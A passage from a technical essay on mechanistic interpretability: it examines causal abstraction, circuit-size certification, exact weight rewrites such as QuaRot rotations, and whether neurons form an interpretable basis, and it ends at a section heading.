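Their own example uses two small networks:

*f* = max(0, max(0, *x*₁) − 1 − max(0, *x*₂))

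*g* = max(0, max(0, *x*₁ − 1) − max(0, *x*₂))

The networks *f* and *g* are equivalent because both output 0 when *x*₁ is below 1, and otherwise the expressions inside their outer brackets are the same. On the input (3, 1), both output 1, but the popular method DeepLIFT gives the two inputs credits of 1.5 and −0.5 in *f*, and 2 and −1 in *g*.

Sundararajan and his co-authors proposed integrated gradients instead. This method moves in a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the input *x* and adds up how sensitive the output *F* is to each feature along the way:

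IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

The output stays at zero for the first half of the path from the baseline (0, 0). In the second half, it rises with *x*₁ and falls with *x*₂, both at a rate of 1. The credits are 3 × ½ = 1.5 and 1 × (−½) = −0.5 for both networks, because the formula depends only on the function they compute.

For the same reason, integrated gradients can't distinguish the two adders. With a baseline of zero and the input (1, 2, 3), it assigns credits of 1, 2 and 3 in both. No other method that obeys the axiom can distinguish them either, so none can report that a network adds *a* and *b* first, which is true of only one of them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends the axiom on the grounds that attributions might otherwise carry information about the implementation, such as the architecture,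 but someone who asks how a network works is asking for some of that information.

This means that a claim about mechanism can be implementation-invariant only relative to narrower changes, such as exact rewrites that reorder the neurons. It is not an objection to the axiom as a rule for attribution, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed the logic the network employs. The axiom also doesn't cover rounding, which usually changes the function slightly. If a network's attributions change after quantization, as Rabbi found for image classifiers, the method has not violated the axiom.

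### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction gives an exact way to compare a network with an algorithm by treating both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from others. An algorithm that adds *a*, *b* and *c* might have those three numbers, a partial sum and the total as its variables, while the network's variables are its activations. To intervene on either model, a researcher fixes some variables at chosen values, then uses the model's rules to calculate everything that depends on them.

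The comparison needs a mapping between the two. Each variable in the algorithm gets its own group of neurons, and a function that reads the variable's value off their activations. No neuron may belong to two groups, though some may belong to none. Together these functions make up τ, which turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. They also determine ω, which turns an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call an algorithm *H* a constructive abstraction of a network *L* if, for every intervention *i* that the mapping covers,

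τ(Run(*L*, *i*)) = Run(*H*, ω(*i*))

A researcher can intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into a state of the algorithm, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Both procedures must produce the same state.

Trained networks rarely meet this condition perfectly, so researchers measure how often the outputs match. Over *N* tests, the interchange-intervention accuracy is

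IIA = (1/*N*) Σₙ 1[*L*(*b*ₙ, *i*ₙ) = *H*(*b*ₙ, ω(*i*ₙ))]

Here *b*ₙ is a base input, *i*ₙ is an intervention that pastes in activations from a donor, and the bracket is 1 if the network and the algorithm give the same output and 0 otherwise. The left-first algorithm scores 1 on the left-first adder. Mapping the algorithm's partial sum onto the place where the right-first adder stores *b* + *c* gives a score of about 0.067 on random digits, because the outputs match only by coincidence. Coincidental matches are far more common on yes-or-no tasks, where guessing can score 0.5.

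By this standard, two networks share a mechanism at the level of a particular algorithm if that algorithm is a causal abstraction of both, even if the mapping is different for each network. Both adders also fit a coarser algorithm that goes from three numbers to their total in one step, as would any network that adds correctly. So we can't say whether the two adders share a mechanism until we specify which intermediate variables matter.

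The standard is also stricter than requiring that a probe can find the information. Suppose the left-first adder stored *b* + *c* in neurons that no later layer reads. A probe would find the sum there, but swapping it would not change the output. Geiger and colleagues built a network of this kind to show that a probe can find information the network doesn't use.

But groups of whole neurons are often too crude. For example, a left-first adder could spread its partial sum, *s* = *a* + *b*, over two neurons with activations *s* + 2*c* and *s* − 2*c*. It outputs three quarters of the first plus one quarter of the second, which equals *s* + *c*. The activations are 9 and −3 on the base input (1, 2, 3), and 23 and −5 on the donor (4, 5, 7). Pasting the donor's 23 into the base run gives an output of 16.5, which fits neither order of adding. However, the average of the two activations is always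 *s*. If we paste in the donor's average, 9, and keep the base's difference between the neurons, 12, the activations become 15 and 3 and the output is 12, as the left-first algorithm predicts.

Switching to averages and differences rotates the axes of activation space, apart from a change of scale. More generally, a researcher can apply any reversible function φ to the activations, replace some of the resulting coordinates with the donor's, and convert back with φ⁻¹. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation φ until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

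One test case was a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, this algorithm did not fit a trained network when each variable had to correspond to a group of neurons, but it did once the researchers allowed a rotation of the network's activations.

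### Several explanations can pass the same test

Even when an algorithm gets a perfect score, other algorithms may fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Another is to check whether only the first is on, check whether only the second is on, and output 1 if either is true.

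Running every possible subnetwork alone revealed 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit's neurons could be labelled as logic gates in an average of 536 ways that were consistent with the activations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for mappings onto the network under which interchange interventions gave perfect results. They found 159, including mappings for both algorithms.

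As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms for the same behaviour or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Different algorithms do conflict, but a network might well contain the same computation twice, as GPT-2 small does with its backup name mover heads. Many of the 85 circuits presumably also overlap.

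XOR is also an unusually weak test because its two inputs have only four combinations, which gives 16 pairings of base and donor, whereas three digits give a million. In the experiments, the number of valid explanations fell as networks had to compute more logic gates at once, up to about four gates. Richer behaviour may still not narrow the explanations enough, since the last few small layers alone of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

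Choosing the circuit with the best score doesn't reliably solve this problem. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits that four automated methods had found in language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, a standard score was higher for the circuit that agreed less often with the full model's answers on new prompts. This happens partly because scoring a circuit means replacing the signals from everything outside it, so the parts inside receive inputs they wouldn't normally get. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected errors, the ranking reversed in 96. Their check on new prompts also involved replacing signals, so it is an imperfect measure too, but two reasonable tests shouldn't disagree this often about which circuit is better.

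Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not mind having several explanations that work. They compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think a unique explanation exists. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer.

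These positions are at least partly compatible, because a unique explanation could exist even if current tests can't identify it. But the layer-by-layer standard has limited use for comparing networks. Two networks could run the same algorithm in different layers, with different activations, and each would then have its own uniquely faithful explanation.

Researchers studying compressed models can mistake a change of explanation for a change of mechanism. A search may find one algorithm in the original model and a different one in its 4-bit copy, even though both algorithms fit both models. Researchers can easily check for this by scoring each algorithm on each model. If all four scores are high, they have no evidence that rounding changed the mechanism.

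### When every algorithm fits

The second threat to causal abstraction comes from the mapping. Rotations are a restricted class of functions, and nothing in the general definition requires φ to be one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. They needed five assumptions:

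- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always give different activations.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The right-first adder shows roughly why this works. It never computes *a* + *b*, but its activations differ for every input, so a sufficiently complicated φ can identify the activations for (1, 2, 3), compute *a* + *b* = 3, and put the 3 in its own coordinate. When a researcher replaces that 3 with the donor's 9, φ⁻¹ only has to return activations that make the network output 12, which exist by the third assumption. The left-first algorithm therefore gets a perfect score even though φ, rather than the network, computes *a* + *b*.

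The proof shows that such mappings exist, but not that anyone can find them. So Sutter and colleagues tried to learn them, using a reversible neural network as φ. On the puzzle about two pairs of objects, rotations worked well in the early layers of a small network and badly in the third. The flexible mapping scored almost perfectly at every layer, so this apparent evidence about where the network keeps its variables disappeared. The flexible mapping even scored above 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

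They then tested the names task on the Pythia models, a family of open language models of various sizes. Their candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable recording whether the names come in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". The flexible mapping reached 100% on untrained models of every size. It also aligned the algorithm with two small trained models that can't do the task, though less well. The largest model they tried, with 410 million parameters, can do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly at every step, including the first. The scores for rotations were more sensible, rising roughly as the model learned the task.

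If the mapping φ is flexible enough, a new search will therefore almost always find the algorithm in the changed model. A researcher who trains a new φ on a pruned model and reports that the algorithm survived may have shown only that φ is powerful. It is much harder to pass a test that applies the original φ to the pruned model.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but draw a milder conclusion from it. They defend a principle of "no computation without abstraction", under which a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system under some mapping. They are also inclined to treat this condition as sufficient when the aim is to explain one fixed behaviour. A researcher can learn from the mapping how to control the network in the algorithm's terms, and on a common view of causal explanation that is most of what an explanation should provide.

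People usually want to know what a system will do in cases they have not tried. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the answers, we expect the child to solve it with arrows too, provided they register "same" and "different" for arrows as they do for faces. An elaborate mapping fitted to the original examples gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and his co-authors suggest that rotations and other linear mappings are justified because they are more likely to pick out variables in a form the network itself uses. They add that other kinds of system may call for other restrictions.

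An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports the emphasis on new cases. When they trained the flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored low. We would expect this if the mapping had memorised what to do with particular names instead of finding a variable that the model uses for names in general.

But a search restricted to linear mappings would miss some variables, since researchers have found small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way. Sutter and colleagues also found that a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even a rotation can partly learn the task. A reasonable precaution is to fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained network and to test the mapping on names, numbers or objects that weren't used to fit it. If the untrained network scores as high as the trained one, the score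 is no evidence about what training produced.

### Which claims an experiment can settle

Even with an agreed mapping, researchers can only try a finite number of swaps. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out how many a claim requires and when no number is enough. Their answer depends on how far the actual mechanism is from the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. They measure this information distance, *D*, by how easily the available experiments can tell the two apart:

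*D* = max over *w* of [ min over θ′ of Σₐ *w*ₐ KL(*P*ₐ(θ) ‖ *P*ₐ(θ′)) ]

Here θ is the actual mechanism and θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that would falsify the claim. Each *a* is a possible experiment, *w*ₐ is the share of trials that use it, and *P*ₐ is the distribution of its results. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the average evidence per trial for one distribution over another. The formula finds the falsifying mechanism that is hardest to rule out, assuming the experimenter divides the trials optimally.

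If *D* is zero, no permitted experiment can certify the claim, however many trials it includes. If *D* is positive, certifying the claim with an error rate of α takes at least log(1/α)/*D* trials on average. At a 5% error rate, log(1/α) is about 3, so the average is at least about 30 trials when the distance *D* is 0.1 and 3,000 when it is 0.001.

The two adders produce identical data for a researcher who sees only inputs and outputs, so *D* is zero for the claim that a network adds *a* and *b* first. The data differ if the researcher can also swap intermediate sums. He and colleagues built a less obvious pair, a recurrent network (one whose units feed back into each other) and a simple chain, which respond identically to every input at a chosen delay. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gave the same odds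 after about four.

They next measured circuit size in trained networks, defining it as the smallest number of components that carries the answer. In their test, called interchange intervention, a set of components is large enough if pasting it in from a donor run makes the output follow the donor more than, say, 90% of the time. They trained 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units each to report whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and tried every possible set of units. All 30 networks were 100% accurate. Ten had a circuit size of two, nineteen had three, and one had four.

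The same was true of language models on the names task. At the 90% threshold, OpenAI's GPT-2 small needs three attention heads. Stanford researchers trained five models with the same architecture, using one recipe and different seeds, and each of these needs two. All six models are between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. OpenAI used a different training recipe from Stanford's, which could explain the difference. But at a 95% threshold, some of the Stanford models need two heads and others need three, though only their seeds differ.

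These numbers are far smaller than the 26 heads in Wang et al.'s circuit because He et al. looked for the fewest heads that can switch the answer, whereas Wang et al. looked for all the heads that contribute to it. He et al. also swapped heads only at the last word of the prompt.

A difference in circuit size is also weaker evidence of a different mechanism than the paper's title suggests, because two heads in one model may do exactly the job that three do in another. The results show that "three heads carry the answer" can be true of one network and false of another that performs equally well, but they don't show whether the two networks use different algorithms.

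### Why a circuit's size can jump

Suppose a model's best pair of heads switches the answer in 90.2% of cases and its best set of three in 96%. With a threshold of 90%, the circuit size is two. If a little more training or a little rounding lowers the pair's rate to 89.8%, the circuit size becomes three, although every head is doing almost exactly what it did before. The model's accuracy can stay the same, because it depends on all the heads working together and not on how well two of them can override the rest.

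He and colleagues observed such jumps during training. In one recurrent network, the size fell from four to three between two checkpoints, while accuracy was 100% at both. In a language model, the size at the 95% threshold went from two to three and back to two over the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. Anyone comparing circuit sizes before and after quantization could therefore report a large structural change when almost nothing has changed. They could also miss a real change, because a pair's success rate could fall from 99% to 91% without affecting the reported size. Publishing the success rates themselves would avoid both problems.

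Checking a claim also takes more trials when the success rate is close to the threshold. The number of trials grows with the inverse square of the gap between them, so a gap of 0.2 percentage points takes about 100 times as many trials as a gap of 2 points. Researchers usually ignore this and estimate success rates on a batch of prompts, then check whether the estimate for any set of heads clears the threshold. When He and colleagues tried this with claims that were false by half a percentage point, they wrongly accepted 38% of them using 100 prompts and 16% using 2,000.

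In their own procedure, they keep testing until the evidence is strong enough for the chosen error rate. They applied it to seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on the names task, capital-city recall and multiple-choice questions. Before each test they recorded a claim of the form "at most *k* heads are enough at this threshold" and the number of trials they expected to need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using 32 to about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range in 89% of cases.

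That success rate mainly shows that the method works with a predictable amount of work, because He and colleagues chose claims that a pilot study had already suggested were true. It doesn't show that published claims about circuits are usually right. Showing that some small set of heads is enough also takes less work than showing that no smaller set would do, because the first takes one example and the second requires ruling out every alternative. Checking all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and checking all the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000.

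Together, both halves give exact sizes for some circuits. Three models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family recall capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needs exactly two heads, while the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models need exactly three. The largest of the seven models ran with 4-bit weights, so its certificates apply only to the 4-bit version.

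## Which findings about weights and neurons survive an exact rewrite

No change to a network's weights could matter less to a user than an exact rewrite, since every output stays the same. Yet exact rewrites falsify many ordinary claims about weights and neurons. A network with two neurons is enough to show this:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 2 ReLU(*x*₁) + 3 ReLU(*x*₂)

ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Neuron 1 takes *x*₁ as input and neuron 2 takes *x*₂, both with an input weight of 1, and their output weights are 2 and 3. On the input (1, 1) the network outputs 5. Setting neuron 1 to zero lowers the output by 2, and setting neuron 2 to zero lowers it by 3. A researcher might reasonably report that neuron 2 has the larger output weight and matters more.

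Swapping the two neurons along with their connections leaves *f* the same, but "neuron 2" is now the neuron that receives *x*₁, and ablating it has an effect of only 2. The report is false as worded, but it is easy to fix by identifying the neuron by its input. The neuron that receives *x*₂ still has the larger output weight, and ablating it still has an effect of 3.

Multiplying neuron 1's input weight in the original network by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 also leaves *f* unchanged, because 0.2 × ReLU(10*x*₁) equals 2 ReLU(*x*₁). The labels and the effect of each ablation stay the same too, but rankings by weight size change. Neuron 1's output weight falls from the second largest of the four weights to the smallest, at 0.2, so magnitude pruning would remove it first. The Wanda method would give that weight the same score as before, because the input it multiplies has grown tenfold,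 but would give the neuron's input weight ten times its old score. The neuron's activation is also ten times higher, so any monitor that compares it with a fixed threshold would need a new threshold.

Splitting a neuron invalidates more findings. If we replace neuron 2 in the original network with two identical halves, each with an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1.5, their sum is still 3 ReLU(*x*₂). This leaves *f* unchanged, but the old label no longer fits any single neuron. The output weights are now 2, 1.5 and 1.5, so neuron 1 ranks first. Ablating one half has an effect of 1.5, compared with 3 for the whole neuron, so neuron 1 also ranks first by ablation. With a hundred copies, ablating any one would have an effect of 0.03, and a researcher who tested neurons singly might conclude that the network hardly uses *x*₂. Ablating all the copies together has an effect of 3 however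 many there are. The effect of ablating one neuron therefore depends partly on how many others do the same job.

Real transformers allow many more rewrites. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) lists the ones that one small design allows: reordering the attention heads, reordering the MLP neurons, scaling each neuron by a positive number, rotating the vectors inside each head, and rotating the whole residual stream.

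Two networks related by an exact rewrite can also stop being equivalent when their weights are rounded. For example, suppose each output weight is stored as a whole number from −7 to 7, multiplied by a scale that both weights share. In the original network, the scale is 3/7, or about 0.43, and the weights 2 and 3 round to 2.14 and 3. In the version with the scaled neuron, the weights 0.2 and 3 round to 0 and 3. On (1, 1), the first network then outputs 5.14 and the second outputs 3. Engineers can use this by choosing, among the equivalent versions of a network, one whose outputs change little when its weights are rounded.

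### Rotating the residual stream

QuaRot, a method for running language models at 4 bits, rewrites a model exactly by using a rotation. A few coordinates of a model's activations are often far larger than the rest, and a shared scale large enough for them leaves no precision for the others. For example, the activation vector (8, 0.4, −0.4, 0.4) has a scale of 8/7 at 4 bits, so the three small numbers round to zero. A Hadamard rotation, which mixes coordinates using only sums and differences, turns the vector into (4.2, 3.4, 4.2, 4.2). The scale is now 0.6, and the rounded vector is (4.2, 3.6, 4.2, 4.2). Rotating that back gives (8.1, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3), which roughly preserves the small numbers.

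A transformer's residual stream can be rotated this way because almost every operation that reads from it or writes to it is a matrix multiplication. If we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation matrix *Q* and every matrix that reads from it by *Q*ᵀ, a block that used to compute *xW* now computes (*xQ*)(*Q*ᵀ*W*). This equals *xW* because *QQ*ᵀ is the identity.

The exception is normalization. Before each block reads the stream, an operation called RMSNorm divides the vector by its length (up to a constant) and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain. The division causes no trouble, since a rotation preserves length. The gains do. With gains of 1 and 2, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8) after the division and (0.6, 1.6) after the gains. If we first rotate it by 90 degrees to (−4, 3), apply the same two steps and rotate back, we get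 (1.2, 0.8). The remedy is to "fold" the gains, which means multiplying them into the weight matrix that comes next. RMSNorm then only divides by length, and

RMSNorm(*xQ*) = RMSNorm(*x*)*Q*

The claim that no operation on the residual stream singles out individual axes is strictly true only after the normalization gains are folded into the weights, but that folding is itself an exact rewrite.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) folds the gains, absorbs a randomized Hadamard rotation into the weights, and then rounds. With weights, activations and the stored attention cache all at 4 bits, Llama 2 70B's perplexity rose by at most 0.47, and the model kept 99% of its accuracy on standard tasks. At 6 and 8 bits, simple rounding caused no loss. But the method cannot absorb every rotation into the weights. Each MLP block needs an extra one at run time, after the neurons have fired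 and before their outputs return to the stream.

An old probe gives meaningless readings on such a model. For example, a probe that reads the second coordinate of the vector above should return 0.4, but on the rotated vector it returns 3.4. The rotation preserves the information, so the rotated probe (½, −½, ½, −½) returns exactly 0.4, or 0.3 after rounding. An SAE needs both its encoder and its decoder rotated, because the encoder reads from the stream and the decoder writes in the stream's coordinates.

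Comparing directions by cosine similarity is just as misleading here. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. A team that found a refusal direction separately in the original model and the QuaRot version would get a similar value when comparing the two, and might conclude that the original direction had vanished. Whoever converted the model has *Q* and can correct for the rotation. Others can run the same text through both models and fit the rotation from the two sets of activations.

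### Carrying tools between separately trained networks

The same remedy partly works on independently trained networks. McCann used nine public versions of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds. An SAE trained on the first version reconstructed the others' activations badly. From the third layer onwards, its average explained variance was negative, which is worse than always guessing the average activation (which scores 0, while perfect reconstruction scores 1).

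McCann then ran one batch of text through both networks and fitted the single rotation *R* that brought their activations closest together. The same SAE, applied to the rotated activations, scored between 0.85 and 0.99. An SAE can need this correction even within one training run. One trained at step 3,000 of the first Pythia model scored −0.86 at step 143,000, and 0.73 after a fitted rotation.

Explained variance, however, is an easy test to pass. In a much smaller model that McCann trained to check brackets, an SAE scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same averages and correlations as real activations. Real activations from another seed scored only slightly higher after rotation, at about 0.98 to 0.99. A high score may therefore show only that the two networks' activations have similar averages and correlations. A more informative test is whether each feature fires on the same words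 in both networks. For the Pythia models, the correlation between a feature's activations in the two networks rose from near zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation. At the best point in the network, about half the features had a correlation above 0.5.

McCann's bracket models also show that networks trained from different seeds are not exact rewrites of each other. After a search over reorderings, scalings and rotations, the largest average squared difference between their weights was still 0.26 to 0.30, far above McCann's threshold of 0.001 for a match. When predictions of how much each component mattered were made on one network and tested on another, their correlations with the measured effects were only 0.52 to 0.69. Some of the mismatch in weights is harmless because it comes from attention heads that the networks barely use. But the claim that trained transformers "compute the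 same function up to an orthogonal rotation" is stronger than these results support.

Networks of different sizes can't be related by a rotation, because their residual streams have different numbers of coordinates. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) instead fitted affine maps, which multiply by any matrix and add a constant. They trained one map from the smaller model to the larger and another back, with a penalty if the two failed to undo each other. They tested the maps by running text through the early layers of one model, converting the activations, and running the result through the later layers of the other.

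Feeding activations from the early layers of GPT-2 small into the later layers of GPT-2 medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08 (lower is better), compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one. The medium model's later layers could thus use the small model's activations, but the combination did no better than the small model alone. Combining two of Google's Gemma 2 models the same way gave a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

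Tools transferred between models in the same way had mixed success. A probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate on Pythia-160M as a probe trained directly on Pythia-160M. Steering vectors for the language of a reply worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Transferred SAEs were much worse than SAEs trained on the larger model, partly because they can only read from and write to a subspace with no more dimensions than the smaller model's residual stream. However, starting from a transferred SAE reduced the training needed for a new one by 30% to 50%.

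The more freedom a fitted map has, the weaker the evidence it gives that two networks are alike. A rotation preserves every distance and angle, so if one rotation matches two networks, their activations have the same geometry. An affine map may stretch some directions and flatten others, so a match shows much less. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) orders standards for agreement between networks by strength. At the strong end, two networks agree on all the distances between inputs. Under weaker standards, they may agree only on which distances are larger, or, weaker still, only on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours.

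The standard that separately trained networks meet depends on how they are trained. Shi and colleagues prove this for linear autoencoders, which compress an input with one matrix and rebuild it with another. The second matrix can undo any invertible change to the first, so exact rewrites include stretching as well as rotation. The training procedure then determines whether distances agree between runs. Several of their predictions failed in experiments on trained networks that did not meet the proofs' assumptions, so the theory is not yet a reliable guide to transformers.

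### Is the rotation uniformly random?

McCann makes a further claim, that the rotation between two seeds is a uniform draw from all possible rotations. If so, the coordinates of one network would tell us nothing about those of another. The first piece of evidence is the distance between *R* and the identity matrix *I*, which leaves everything in place. In *d* dimensions,

‖*R* − *I*‖² = 2*d* − 2 tr(*R*)

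where tr(*R*), the trace, is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. With 512 coordinates, a uniformly random rotation should give a distance of about √1024 = 32.00, and McCann measured an average of 31.99.

The agreement shows only that the trace is close to zero. Solving the equation for 31.99 gives a trace of about 0.3. A random reordering of the coordinates has a trace of about 1, because on average one coordinate stays where it was. The reordering's distance is therefore 31.97, which is inside the range McCann observed, 31.94 to 32.03 for the middle 80% of cases. So the distance doesn't distinguish a thorough scrambling of the coordinates from a mere reordering.

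McCann anticipated a version of this objection and also compared eigenvalues, which describe the angles through which *R* turns vectors. These angles were spread around the circle as expected for a uniform draw. But a matrix that moves every coordinate along by one place and the last to the front would pass both tests, even though it isn't random. Its trace is zero, so its distance is exactly 32, and its 512 eigenvalues are evenly spaced. Eigenvalues measure how far a matrix turns vectors but not which directions it turns, and a uniform draw has to be random in both.

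A third measurement does rule out relabelling. McCann searched for the reordering closest to each *R*. The distance would be zero for a true relabelling, but it was 29.6, about what the same search finds for a random matrix. Most directions in one network therefore don't lie along single coordinates of the other. A few special coordinates could still correspond undetected, since a single matching pair would change the distance by only about 0.03. The 56 rotations are also not independent samples, because they come from eight pairs of networks, all involving the first seed, at seven points along the stream.

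QuaRot gives a reason to suspect that some coordinates are special. It found outliers in Llama 2 7B and eliminated them with a rotation. If training left every network in a uniformly random set of coordinates, no coordinate would stand out, and there would have been no outliers to remove. Exact rewrites make all sets of coordinates equally good for computing the function, but training may still favor some over others. Llama is a different model from Pythia, so this is only a reason for doubt.

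Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Before any correction, the decoder vectors of SAEs trained on different seeds had an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. McCann explains this by proposing that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated frame. But a decoder has to write in its own network's coordinates, so if the networks' coordinates are unrelated, the decoder vectors should be too. The best chance match in a dictionary of 4,096 entries would have a cosine below 0.2. Perhaps the SAEs all started from the same random values and moved little during training. Comparing each decoder with its starting values would show whether this happened.

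None of this matters much to someone who only wants to move a tool. The tool fails without the rotation, whether or not the rotation is uniformly random, and one batch of text is enough to fit the rotation.

### Why neurons are different

Inside the MLP block, a rotation changes the result because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive 1 and −1, so that they output (1, 0). If we rotate (1, −1) by 90 degrees to (1, 1), apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). An exact rewrite can still reorder or scale the neurons, but it cannot mix them. Researchers call a set of axes privileged when the architecture treats them differently from other directions in this way.

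Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how much this matters in Llama 3.1 8B, using subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They ranked the parts of the model by estimated influence on the answer, kept the top ones, replaced the rest with average values, and checked how much of the preference for the right verb remained.

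About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results, while circuits made of coordinates of the MLP blocks' output had to be about 100 times larger. This is expected from the symmetries, since the output goes into the residual stream, where the axes are arbitrary. More surprisingly, the neurons did as well as SAE features. A lot of earlier work had concluded that neurons were a poor basis after comparing SAEs with the output coordinates instead of the neurons themselves.

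The neuron ranking is also sensible. It scores each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation by the answer's sensitivity to that neuron. If an exact rewrite scales the activation up by 10, the change grows tenfold and the sensitivity shrinks tenfold, so the score stays the same. Splitting a neuron in two would still halve its score, and a count of 200 neurons could become 400.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) disputes the older view that neurons mix unrelated concepts because a network has more concepts than neurons, an arrangement called superposition. In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job and another 7% had two related ones. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to neurons growing from one concept into its neighbours. For example, one neuron at first responded to the letters "iy", later in training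 also to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and notes that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before an auditor ignores it.

A neuron's activation has a positive and a negative side, called poles, and an exact rewrite can swap them. Most recent language models use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums after passing only one of them (the gate) through a nonlinear curve. Flipping the signs of the other sum's weights and of the neuron's output weights swaps the poles but leaves the function unchanged. The finding that a neuron's two poles do different jobs therefore survives the rewrite, although which pole is called "positive" is a convention.

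Cammarata's colleagues supplied more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many MLP "experts". Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could also tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

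The sparsity figure needs two qualifications. First, if "weakest" refers to the raw activation, an exact rewrite can change the ranking, because multiplying a gated neuron's non-gate sum by 10 and dividing its output vector by 10 would make a weak activation look strong. Multiplying each activation by the length of the vector that the neuron writes would remove the problem. Second, the figure varies with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed 23 open models the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons grew about twentyfold, so larger models may still leave more to explain.

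Describing a neuron by what it writes is safer than describing it by what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts look unrelated, and the automated description of the neuron's activations doesn't mention John, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". Across the cases sampled in the paper, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The description "this neuron adds John" also survives a rotation of the residual stream, because the matrix that converts the stream into words rotates with it.

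These results don't conflict with McCann's. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained transformer at full capacity probably packs extra features into the residual stream as almost perpendicular directions, but not into its neurons. The stream needs compression more, and packing features everywhere would create too much interference. On this view, researchers can study neurons directly but need fitted directions or dictionaries for the stream. The argument is mainly theoretical, though it fits the large gap Arora and colleagues found between neurons and output coordinates.

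### Whether a neuron in one network has a counterpart in the next

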